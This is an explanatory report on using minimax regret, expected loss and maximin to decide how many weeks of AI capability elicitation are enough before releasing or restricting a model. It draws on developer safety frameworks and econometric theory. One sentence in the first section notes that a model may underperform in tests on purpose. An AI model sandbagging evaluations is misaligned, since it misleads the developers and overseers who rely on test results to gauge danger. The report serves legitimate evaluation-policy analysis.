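# Minimax Regret and How Much Capability Elicitation Is Enough

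## What is being decided when capability testing stops?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Companies and governments do it to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or cause other severe harm. Testers can always try another prompt, another tool or another month of training, but at some point they stop, and someone decides whether to release the model. Minimax regret is a criterion for decisions in which nobody can defend a probability for the thing that matters most. The criterion is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice for the true state of the world. The question is how much testing this criterion implies, and whether that is a sensible amount.

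A newly trained model rarely shows everything it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes ways to draw out more. Testers can prompt the model to split a task into steps, give it access to a command line or the internet, or generate many answers and keep the best one. They can also build a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of work and revision, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through a short round of extra training on chosen examples. The institute calls this work "part science, part craft" and finds that methods carry over poorly from one model or task to another.

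### Why a failed test proves little

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can write a working exploit for a piece of software. If it writes one, they know it can. If it doesn't, either the model lacks the ability or the testers haven't found how to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled method for telling when elicitation is as good as it could be. They cite a benchmark on which a new scaffold raised one model's score from 5% to 71%. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its protocol for testing and safeguarding its strongest models, likewise treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

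A failure to elicit a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it, and how strong that evidence is depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that testers need only do better than attackers would, and testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or fine-tuning access that the public lacks. Those advantages shrink if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the worry is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. In either case, a failure after two months of skilled work is stronger evidence than a failure after an afternoon. How much stronger depends on how quickly the work would have found the capability if the model had it.

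### The choice and its price

If testing finds the capability, the decision is comparatively easy. The developer restricts the model, either by withholding it or by adding heavy safeguards. The decision is harder when the testers have spent some effort e, measured in weeks, and found nothing. The developer must then either release the model or restrict it anyway.

The developer's decision can go wrong in two ways. The developer may release a model with a missed capability, meaning a dangerous capability that testing did not reveal. This error causes extra harm L, which is how much more harm a dangerous model does when it is released without safeguards than when it is restricted. Or the developer may restrict a harmless model, which loses the benefit B that people would have had from using it.

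Each week of testing costs the developer c, whether or not the capability exists. This includes staff, computing and delay. Delay clearly matters to developers. In the update log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests ran three days past its deadline, which gave the teams time to refine their elicitation. The company also admits there that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing among them. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid "rushed elicitation".

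The remaining quantity is the detection rate λ (lambda), the rate at which testing finds a capability that is present. In the simplest model, each week of testing has the same chance of success, no matter how many earlier weeks failed. The chance of still missing the capability after effort e is then exp(−λe), which falls as effort increases but never reaches zero. With λ at 0.5 per week, that chance is 61% after one week, 14% after four and just under 2% after eight.

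For the other numbers, a running example uses c = 1, B = 50 and L = 1000, with every cost measured in weeks of testing. Restricting a harmless model then costs as much as fifty weeks of testing, and releasing a dangerous one costs twenty times that. These figures are only illustrative. The constant λ is also a simplification, and probably a generous one, because real testers try their best ideas first and the fifth week of prompting is likely to find less than the first. L has to include harm to everyone. A developer bears much of c and B, but strangers would bear most of L, so a calculation that included only the developer's own costs would undervalue testing.

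### Why a prior probability is hard to defend

A tester who assigned the capability a probability before testing could use the results to decide whether to release or restrict the model. After four weeks of failure in the running example, a tester who began at even odds should, by Bayes' rule, put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 12%, and one who began at 5% should put it at about 0.7%. With these values of L and B, releasing has the lower average loss only when that chance is below 50/1050, or about 4.8%. The first tester would therefore restrict the model and the second would release it, even though both saw the same evidence.

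Little evidence supports either starting figure. Estimating a frequency requires a series of comparable cases, but developers build each new model to differ from the old ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that evaluators have no track record of forecasting future models' capabilities, and may have few generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

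Elicitation methods also keep improving, and a technique invented after the release can turn an old failure into a success. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes some headroom for such gains but calls estimating them "very difficult given the state of research today". Methods carry over poorly between models, so a tester's record on the last model is a weak guide to both λ and the prior for the next. A model may also underperform in tests on purpose, which makes its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

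People still put numbers on the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators and dated May 2026, describes estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in 2024 that a model scoring below one hour on METR's scale of task length was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A Bayesian would add that every decision to release a model implies something about the probability of harm, whether or not anyone writes it down.

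That is fair, but in practice it doesn't help much in defending the number to someone who started from a different one. This gets harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

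### How much elicitation do developers and the EU require?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published protocol for testing its strongest models and acting on the results. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists seven of the twelve as addressing elicitation, meaning they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

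Developers usually judge whether they have tested enough by comparison with what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's 2025 framework aims to approximate the most that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI (2026) still describes that framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar test. Its researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, using resources from which one could extrapolate to realistic attackers.

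Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) commits the company to seek "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power. The company also concedes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. It responds by being conservative, partly through alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. This kind of safety margin substitutes for effort, but its proper size depends on how much the testers are missing, which they don't know.

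Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the European Union's version in a chapter on safety and security. The Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the relevant rules in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to match them to the abilities of likely misusers and to the way people will use the model. This standard covers the quality of the methods, not how long a developer must apply them, so three days of testing could meet it as well as three months.

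Anthropic's early policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both with general requirements, arguing that specific methods go out of date as research advances. The flat percentage may not be a great loss, since it took no account of the stakes, but an outsider could at least have checked it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

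Developers have been more definite about what to do when testing leaves the question open. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic undertook to act as though a model had passed the threshold whenever it could not make the case that the model had not. OpenAI reports having done the same with some of its models, without direct evidence that they had passed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Caution at that level is a heavy burden, because the guideline for a "Critical" cybersecurity rating in OpenAI's 2025 framework is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

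The same framework also allows the opposite response when tests find nothing. If a model scores below the preset marks on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action, or it may ask for a deeper study. Google DeepMind likewise deems a model acceptable when its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels. The outcome depends on whether a developer treats an empty result as grounds to release the model or restricts it because the capability has not been ruled out. OpenAI leaves that choice to what it calls "holistic judgment".

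METR's 2024 example protocol for testing whether models can do serious harm autonomously comes closest to giving a stopping rule. Testers keep improving the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the basic check on whether they have done enough is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance. They then repeat the test tasks until the 95% confidence interval for the score, corrected for early stopping, lies below the danger threshold. If they give up before that, they treat the model as above the threshold. METR wanted a protocol that a small team could complete in around a month for a few million dollars.

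The rule about repeated runs is exact, but it covers only chance variation. A hundred runs with a poor scaffold will produce a narrow interval around a score that is too low. The question about another team addresses the main problem, weak elicitation, but answering it takes judgment. Neither compares another week of testing with the harm it might prevent.

The testing provisions in these documents don't specify when another week of testing stops being worthwhile. Minimax regret can sometimes provide an answer without requiring a prior. No published paper appears to apply it to elicitation effort, so this report combines results from other fields, chiefly statistics and econometrics, where researchers use the criterion to choose between treatments and to decide how large a trial should be. The theorems come from those fields, but the simple five-quantity model above and the conclusions about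 AI testing drawn from it were developed for this report.

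## What is regret, and why minimise its largest value?

Minimax regret came out of a theory of statistics that Abraham Wald developed from 1939 until his book *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950. Wald treated statistics as a way to decide what to do, while most statisticians before him had used it to decide what to conclude from data.

The theory starts from a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be as far as the decision-maker knows. The decision-maker then chooses what Wald called a statistical decision function, a rule that gives an action for every possible result in the data. One such rule is "Test for twelve weeks, restrict the model if the capability turns up and release it if it doesn't." Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald scored a rule separately in each state, by its average loss over the possible data.

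We can discard a rule as inadmissible if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, testing a model for twelve weeks and then restricting it whatever the result is inadmissible, because restricting it on the first day achieves the same thing without the twelve weeks. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) describes Wald's procedure in three steps, and the last is to choose a criterion for selecting among the admissible rules.

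Someone with a prior probability for each state could average each rule's scores, weighted by those probabilities, and choose the rule with the lowest average. For people without a prior, Wald proposed the minimax criterion, which picks the rule whose largest loss is smallest. Economists who count gains instead of losses call the same criterion maximin. Wald and his contemporaries also applied these ideas to the question of when someone paying for observations should stop and act, as in Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick's *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949).

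### Savage's ladder

The American statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and thought maximin "ultrapessimistic". He complained, in a passage Manski quotes, that maximin could leave a person behaving as if in complete ignorance no matter how many relevant experiments they had run.

Savage (1972) gives an example in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A man is about to climb a ladder when he realises it may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. If he uses the old one, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. The maximin choice is to throw the old ladder away, because then he can't lose more than 1. Now suppose he can first test the ladder for free. Unless the test is perfect, any plan that keeps the ladder after a good result carries some chance of injury if the ladder is defective, so its worst average loss is above 1. The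 maximin choice is therefore still to throw the ladder away.

Savage's remedy was to minimise the largest regret instead of the largest loss. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, since the man pays 1 and forgoes 1, and climbing a defective one has a regret of 9, so without a test he should still replace the ladder. He should use a free test if it misses fewer than two in nine defective ladders and passes at least some of the sound ones, because following it would bring his largest regret below 2.

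Savage took little credit for minimax regret. Wald had considered it typical for the best action in each state to have zero loss, which makes loss and regret equal. Savage had assumed that Wald meant regret until Wald told him otherwise.

Savage also disliked the word "regret", which he thought was too emotional and might suggest that people eventually find out how much they lost through their mistake. Often they don't find out. For example, a developer that restricts a harmless model may never learn that it was harmless, but its regret is still 50.

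### Three options for a model awaiting release

The same calculation applies to the model in the running example. There are two possible states, one where the model has the capability and one where it doesn't. The developer's three options are to release the model now, restrict it now, or test it for 12.4 weeks and release it if testing doesn't find the capability. For these values of c, λ and L, testing for 12.4 weeks minimises the largest regret.

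| Option | Loss if absent | Loss if present | Regret if absent | Regret if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1050 | 0 | 1000 |
| Restrict now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Test for 12.4 weeks, then release if nothing is found | 12.4 | 64.4 | 12.4 | 14.4 |

The only entry that needs explaining is the 64.4. If the capability is present, the developer pays for 12.4 weeks of testing and will almost certainly find it, restrict the model and lose 50. There is a 0.2% chance of missing it, which adds about 2 to the average loss. (The developer completes all 12.4 weeks here even if it finds the capability on the first day, which is wasteful but keeps the sums simple.)

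The best loss is 0 when the capability is absent and 50 when it is present, which gives the regrets in the last two columns.

A developer following maximin compares the largest losses, which are 1050, 50 and 64.4, and picks "restrict now". Cheaper or better tests wouldn't change this choice. Even if testing were free, any plan that could miss the capability and release the model would have an average loss above 50 in the bad state. The developer would therefore restrict every model that might be dangerous and have no reason to test any of them.

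Minimax regret picks the test, whose largest regret is 14.4, compared with 50 for restricting and 1000 for releasing. The criterion also allows randomising, and Savage's own examples often end in a coin toss, but here randomising reduces the largest regret much less than testing does. The best lottery between releasing and restricting releases the model about one time in twenty and has a largest regret of 47.6. Adding a small chance of immediate restriction to the testing plan would reduce the 14.4 by less than a week.

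### Why look at the largest regret?

Savage defends the criterion by imagining that someone with inside information challenges the decision-maker and recommends a different action. The decision-maker can answer that their own choice will leave them at most a certain amount worse off than the best available action would have, while the challenger's choice could leave them far worse off. Savage found this answer persuasive only when that amount is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk, and when the states that make the alternatives look bad are at least somewhat credible. He thought such cases were common because people can often buy information cheaply when the stakes are high.

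The running example fits that description. The developer can tell a critic who is sure the model is harmless that testing wasted at most 12.4 weeks. The developer can tell a critic who is sure it is dangerous that the average loss from not restricting it at once is 14.4. Neither critic can offer the other a comparable assurance.

Savage also interpreted the criterion as a way for a group to decide when its members agree about values but disagree about probabilities. The group picks the option that no member considers a large mistake. The two testers who started from 5% and from even odds, and who disagreed after four weeks of failure, are such a group. Their disagreement matters less if they plan before testing starts. Averaging the losses in the table shows that anyone whose prior is between about 1.2% and 72%, including both testers, would prefer the 12.4-week test to either immediate option.

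The criterion looks less attractive outside that range, as one of Savage's own examples shows. Someone is offered an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, they would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone in 1954 would have thought it a bad bet. The criterion takes into account whether a state is possible, but not how likely it is. A small model that could barely write a working program would therefore get the same 12.4 weeks of testing as the strongest model in the world if the developer counted "present" as possible for both and the costs and detection rate were the same.

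The developer can avoid that absurdity by removing "present" from the list of possible states for the small model. That is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about probability, and Manski accepts that the state space is ultimately subjective. With minimax regret, the developer doesn't have to choose between probabilities of 5% and 50%, which is the hard part for a frontier model, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are too remote to count.

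Savage gave up on minimax regret. In a preface written in 1971, after he had become a convinced Bayesian, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once tried to justify. Econometricians revived minimax regret around 2000, largely because of how it works with clinical trial data. Maximin ignores the trial results altogether, as Manski points out, whereas in common designs minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) still recommends using maximum regret to measure how informative a trial is.

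Minimax regret doesn't make use of every test, though. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, proved that for any table with at least three states, the minimax rule would ignore some experiment, whether the table contains losses or regrets. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that Bayesians would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler adds that one can always devise an experiment worth buying for someone who minimises maximum regret, whereas under maximin no experiment has value in some problems.

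That seems to answer Savage's original complaint, but Parmigiani's theorem still gives reason for caution in AI testing. The table above has only two states, and a realistic one would have at least a third, in which the capability is present but the testers' methods can't elicit it.

### When a third option changes the ranking of two others

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose there are two possible states, and option A has losses of 0 and 10 in them, while option B has losses of 6 and 5. The lowest losses available are 0 in the first state and 5 in the second, so A's largest regret is 5 and B's is 6, and minimax regret selects A. Adding an option C, with losses of 20 and 0, reduces the lowest loss in the second state to 0. A's largest regret is then 10, B's is still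 6 and C's is 20, so minimax regret selects B.

| Option | Losses | Regrets with A and B only | Regrets with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 0, 5 | 0, 10 |
| B | 6, 5 | 6, 0 | 6, 5 |
| C | 20, 0 | – | 20, 0 |

C's largest regret is the highest of the three, so nobody following the criterion would choose it. But adding C lowers the best available loss in the second state from 5 to 0, which raises A's largest regret to 10 and leaves B's at 6. Someone following the criterion would now choose B, even though neither A nor B has changed.

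The statistician Herman Chernoff published this objection in 1954 and called it "very serious". He thought it obvious that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a condition that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage agreed that the behaviour was odd, and compared it to a customer who settles on duck instead of chicken after hearing that the butcher also has goose. He replied that the criterion was a rule of thumb for people who had no workable idea of "best", and that nobody claimed it found the best option. Anyone with a fully consistent ranking of options, he argued, would in effect already have a prior. He also thought the reversal looked natural in a group, since a committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once some members learned they could have goose.

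The same thing can happen to a developer. Suppose it has a fourth option of holding the model back and spending heavily to protect the systems the model might attack. This loses 200 if the capability is absent and only 10 if it is present. The best loss in the "present" column falls from 50 to 10, so the regret of every other option in that column rises by 40. The largest regret from testing becomes 54.4, while the largest regret from restricting the model now is still 50. Adding the fourth option therefore changes the minimax regret choice from testing to restricting, even though the fourth option would not itself be chosen, because its largest regret is 200.

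Other criteria have faults too. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared several of them against a list of axioms, and none satisfies them all. Maximin satisfies Chernoff's axiom but fails another, that adding the same amount to every loss in one state should make no difference. If some unrelated misfortune added 100 to the developer's loss whenever the capability was absent, the largest losses in the first table would become 1050, 150 and 112.4, and maximin would switch from restricting to testing. The regrets would not change. Giving every state an equal probability fails a third axiom, because splitting "present" into two kinds of dangerous capability would raise the total probability of danger from a half to two thirds.

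These axioms also do less to single out a decision rule when one state is worse than another whatever anyone does. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap, and that the axioms for minimax regret depend on overlap in a similar way. In the developer's first table, the two ranges meet only at 50, because losses are at most 50 when the capability is absent and at least 50 when it is present.

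Later theorists have disagreed about how much Chernoff's objection matters. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats failures of independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which a person can't attach a definite probability. On this view, the reversal comes from the same ignorance that led people to use the criterion. Manski argues that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes someone worse off. When the criterion selects a single option, that option is always admissible, and when several options tie, at least one of them is normally admissible.

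Manski's reply is good for a planner who takes the list of options as given, but weaker for a developer that draws up its own list. A company that wanted to avoid three months of testing could add the protection programme, and one that wanted to avoid restricting its model could leave the programme out. Either could then present the result as the output of a formal rule. Adding bad options wouldn't work, because an option can change the regrets of others only if it is the best one in some state. The practical safeguard is for the developer to publish its feasible options before anyone calculates a regret.

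### Who pays for the tests?

Regret is the developer's loss minus the loss of someone who already knows whether the model is dangerous. That person would release a harmless model on the first day and lose nothing, or restrict a dangerous one on the first day and lose 50. No real developer can match this, so even the best plan in the table has a regret of 14.4. Because that person doesn't need to test, every week of testing counts as regret, whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

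Another of Savage's examples shows which costs count towards regret. A player faces three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess which kind is the odd one out. A wrong guess costs 8, and the player may pay 1 to look at one coin first. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and bonus don't affect regret, because the player can't control them. The fee adds to regret because the player could have declined to look. Guessing by coin toss, without looking, has a regret of 4. Looking at one coin at random and guessing the other kind is wrong one time in three, so its regret is 1 plus 8/3, or about 3.7, which makes paying to look slightly better.

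Suppose the law required four weeks of testing before any decision about a model. Everyone would have to spend those weeks testing, including someone who already knew the truth, so they would not count towards regret. The regrets of the 12.4-week plan would fall to 8.4 and 10.4, while those of restricting the model regardless of the results would stay at 50 and 0. The best total testing time would still be 12.4 weeks, because the regret of every plan that lasts at least four weeks would fall by the same amount.

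The answer changes if the benchmark must include as much testing as the developer does. Testing then adds nothing to regret, which leaves only the harm from a missed capability, 1000 × exp(−λe). This is about 2 after 12.4 weeks and 0.05 after 20. Another week always reduces it, so no finite amount of testing minimises the largest regret.

Manski and Tetenov measure regret this way for clinical trials, leaving out the cost of the trial, and set a tolerance, ε, to get a finite answer. They call a rule ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε in every state, and look for a sample large enough for such a rule to exist. In the running example, a tolerance of 10 would require 9.2 weeks of testing and a tolerance of 1 would require 13.8. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference between treatments that would matter to a clinician. AI testing has no established equivalent, but a developer that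 includes the cost of testing in its regret doesn't need one.

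## How much testing do minimax regret, expected loss and maximin each recommend?

Under minimax regret, the developer in the running example would test for 12.4 weeks, the length with the smallest maximum regret. That length follows from the costs with a little calculus, and the same model shows what the developer would do under expected loss and maximin. These derivations are new applications of the criteria to capability testing.

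Suppose the developer chooses a testing time e in advance and completes all of it. It restricts the model if testing finds the capability and releases it otherwise. Its regret is the cost of the testing plus, if the capability is present, the expected harm from missing it:

- ce if the capability is absent
- ce + L·exp(−λe) if the capability is present

### Where the 12.4 weeks comes from

The regret is always higher when the capability is present, so the developer only has to make ce + L·exp(−λe) as small as possible. Another week of testing adds c to this sum, but it also lowers the expected harm from a miss, at a rate of λL·exp(−λe) per week. At the start of testing that rate is 500 in the running example, against a cost of 1. It halves about every ten days, and the developer should stop when it has fallen to c. This happens at

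e* = (1/λ) ln(λL/c).

With the running numbers, e* is 2 × ln 500, or 12.4 weeks. The chance of a miss is then one in 500.

Multiplying L by ten adds only 4.6 weeks of testing, because L is inside a logarithm. This helps, since L is probably hard to estimate to within a factor of ten. If a developer plans for an L of 1000 when the true figure is 10,000, its largest regret is 32.4. Planning for the true figure would have meant 17 weeks of testing and a largest regret of 19. The tenfold underestimate therefore raises the largest regret by only about 70%.

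The test's largest regret of 14.4 is an average over the possible test results. If the capability is present, the developer's regret will be 12.4 in 499 cases out of 500 and 1012.4 in the other. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of how economists use these criteria to design studies, stresses that a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the procedure for producing recommendations, not to the recommendation from a particular sample. The guarantee therefore offers little comfort to a developer that has just released a dangerous model.

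The restriction cost B doesn't appear in the formula for e*. It matters because the developer can always restrict the model at once and accept a largest regret of B. As L increases, the best test becomes longer and its largest regret rises, until restricting at once is the better choice. The switch comes at

L = (c/λ) exp(λB/c − 1),

which is about 5.3×10^10 in the running example. Just below that point the developer tests for 48 weeks, and just above it the developer doesn't test at all.

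If a week of testing cost a million dollars, an L of 5.3×10^10 would be several hundred times the world's annual economic output. But the switching point is very sensitive to B, the cost of restricting a harmless model. If B were equal to the cost of 20 weeks of testing instead of 50, the developer would stop testing and restrict the model at once for any L above about 16,000.

### What a prior changes

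A developer that minimises expected loss also needs p, its prior probability that the capability is present. It can work with average regret instead of average loss, because for a given prior the two differ by the same amount for every plan. The average regret of testing for e weeks is ce + pL·exp(−λe), which is lowest at

e = (1/λ) ln(pλL/c).

This is the minimax-regret formula with pL in place of L. Someone who was certain that the capability was present, but could not restrict the model without finding it first, would therefore choose the same 12.4 weeks. A prior below 1 shortens the test by (1/λ) ln(1/p), whatever c and L are, so each tenfold drop in p removes 4.6 weeks.

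At a prior of 1%, the best plan is to test for 3.2 weeks. That test would miss the capability one time in five, so the plan's largest regret is about 203. The table compares the best plan for each of several priors with the 12.4-week test.

| Prior that the capability is present | Plan with the lowest expected loss | Average regret of that plan | Average regret of the 12.4-week test | Largest regret of the expected-loss plan |
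|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release at once | 1.0 | 12.4 | 1000 |
| 1% | Test for 3.2 weeks | 5.2 | 12.4 | 203 |
| 5% | Test for 6.4 weeks | 8.4 | 12.5 | 46.4 |
| 50% | Test for 11.0 weeks | 13.0 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| 90% | Restrict at once | 5.0 | 14.2 | 50 |

Testing has the lowest expected loss only for priors between about 0.2% and 72%. Below 0.2%, the loss from even the first day of testing exceeds the harm that day is expected to prevent. Above 72%, the developer is so likely to restrict the model anyway that testing to confirm the danger isn't worthwhile. As the prior increases, the recommended testing time rises to nearly 12 weeks and then drops to zero.

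A developer that starts with a 1% estimate of the chance of danger and finds nothing in 3.2 weeks of testing should lower it to 0.2%. One that starts at 50% and finds nothing in 11 weeks should lower it to 0.4%. Both figures are far below 4.8%, the point at which restricting the model becomes better than releasing it, so releasing it after either test is consistent with the developer's prior.

The case for expected loss is easiest to see over many decisions. Suppose a developer tests a hundred models, of which one has the capability. Testing each for 3.2 weeks takes 322 weeks, and the expected harm from missing the dangerous one adds 200, for a total of 522. Testing each for 12.4 weeks takes 1243 weeks and leaves an expected harm of 2, for a total of 1245. A developer who trusts the 1% figure and tests each model for 3.2 weeks therefore reduces the total by more than half.

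If ten of the hundred models are dangerous instead, the total is 2322 with the shorter tests and 1263 with the longer ones. The totals are equal when about 4.7% of the models have the capability. A tester who believes the rate is 1% should therefore prefer the short test unless the true rate might be nearly five times higher. That isn't a wide margin, given how little evidence supports any prior for a new frontier model.

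Some work on AI evaluation already uses priors. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule for deciding when to stop evaluating a language model, partly because a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. Evaluators stop collecting results where their estimates are precise enough and turn to tasks where they are still uncertain, so as to gain as much information as possible from each observation. In the formula above, by contrast, the value of another week depends on the harm it might prevent.

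### Why maximin leaves no room for testing

As the earlier comparison of three options showed, a developer following maximin restricts the model without testing it, because any test that could miss the capability has a largest possible loss above 50. This is true for any L above zero.

Economists who study costly experiments have met the same problem. Adusumilli (2022), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, considers someone who pays for each observation while comparing two treatments. Adusumilli rules out minimising the largest loss in a footnote, because someone following that rule would never experiment and would always keep the existing treatment. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, study a researcher who can act on an initial study or pay for a follow-up. They find that a researcher following the same rule would never approve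 a new policy, because the policy's effect might be arbitrarily bad.

This also happens outside models with sampling costs. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines partial identification, where even unlimited data would leave a range of possible answers. In a large class of such problems, maximin often selects rules that ignore the data.

Manski describes maximin as intentionally ultra-conservative, and some people may want that for a model that could help build a biological weapon. But minimax regret often leads to the same choice if restricting the model loses little or the possible harm is vast. In the running example, the developer would restrict at once under either criterion if B were below 14.4 or L were above 5.3×10^10. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two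 criteria, although they agree only in special cases. These are two such cases. The criteria disagree when restricting a harmless model loses more than the test and its remaining risk combined, and maximin then seems hard to defend.

Maximin does have the practical advantage that a developer can follow it without estimating the detection rate, knowing only that L is positive. Someone who believed that every available value of λ was a guess might reasonably prefer a crude rule to a precise answer based on a bad number. Even so, developers' actual policies are less strict than maximin. Anthropic's 2025 commitment to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise still allowed testing to provide the evidence, whereas under maximin no imperfect test would be enough.

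### What a lottery adds

The developer can reduce its largest regret slightly below 14.4 by randomising. Suppose it restricts the model at once with probability q and otherwise tests for e weeks. If the model is dangerous, testing has its larger regret and restricting at once has none, so a small q lowers the regret in that state. It also raises the regret if the model is harmless. The best randomisation makes the two regrets equal.

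In the running example, q is about 5% and the test lasts 11.8 weeks. If the capability is absent, the developer has a 5% chance of a regret of 50 and a 95% chance of a regret of 11.8, for an average of 13.8. If it is present, the developer has a 5% chance of no regret and a 95% chance of a regret of 14.6 (11.8 from the weeks of testing plus 2.8 of expected harm), which also averages 13.8.

Statisticians show that no other plan does better by treating the problem as a game against nature. The developer chooses a plan, and nature chooses a prior to make the developer's average regret as high as possible. Nature's best choice is the least favourable prior, the one under which the lowest average regret that any plan can achieve is highest. In the running example, this prior is about 72%.

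The best plan is either to release at once or to test when the prior probability of danger is below 72%, and to restrict at once when it is above 72%. The best plan's average regret rises with the prior until it peaks at 13.8 at 72%, then falls. At that prior, an expected-loss tester is indifferent between restricting at once, testing for 11.8 weeks, and choosing between the two by lottery, and no plan has an average regret below 13.8. A plan's maximum regret can't be smaller than its average, so 13.8 is the lowest maximum regret that anyone can achieve with a test of fixed length.

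Adusumilli proves a result of the same form for an experimenter comparing two treatments. The minimax-regret rule minimises expected loss under a least favourable prior, and that prior puts all its weight on two possibilities. Every minimax-regret rule in the problem Epanomeritakis and Viviano study also minimises expected loss under a least favourable prior.

The least favourable prior of 72% is a by-product of the minimax regret calculation, and a developer can use the plan without believing the prior. It depends on the cost of testing, which a belief about the model shouldn't. If each week of testing cost twice as much, the prior would fall to 53% with no new evidence about the model. Epanomeritakis and Viviano report the same dependence on cost in their own problem, where it made some of their proofs harder.

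Randomising has a larger effect when the stakes are higher, as the next table shows for the same c, λ and B.

| Extra harm L | Without randomising | Largest regret | With randomising | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | Test for 12.4 weeks | 14.4 | Restrict at once 5% of the time, otherwise test for 11.8 weeks | 13.8 |
| 10^6 | Test for 26.2 weeks | 28.2 | Restrict at once 8% of the time, otherwise test for 24.7 weeks | 26.7 |
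| 10^9 | Test for 40.1 weeks | 42.1 | Restrict at once 15% of the time, otherwise test for 37.0 weeks | 39.0 |
| 10^12 | Restrict at once | 50 | Restrict at once 60% of the time, otherwise test for 46.7 weeks | 48.7 |

The sudden drop from 48 weeks of testing to none disappears when the developer doesn't have to choose one plan or the other. As L grows, the developer skips testing and restricts at once more and more often, and when it does test, it never tests for more than 48 weeks.

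Other researchers find that randomising matters most when data can't settle the question. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that the minimax-regret choice between two policies is random when the range of answers that data can't rule out is large compared with the noise in the data. The choice approaches a 50/50 split as that range grows. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* examines a class of problems with infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which randomise for some results.

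*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) compares maximin with minimax regret, both with and without randomising, and gets three different rules. It concludes that a rule can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion. The developer's problem also has three answers: restrict at once, test for 12.4 weeks, or draw lots.

I doubt any developer would adopt the lottery, and in the running example it wouldn't lose much by refusing.

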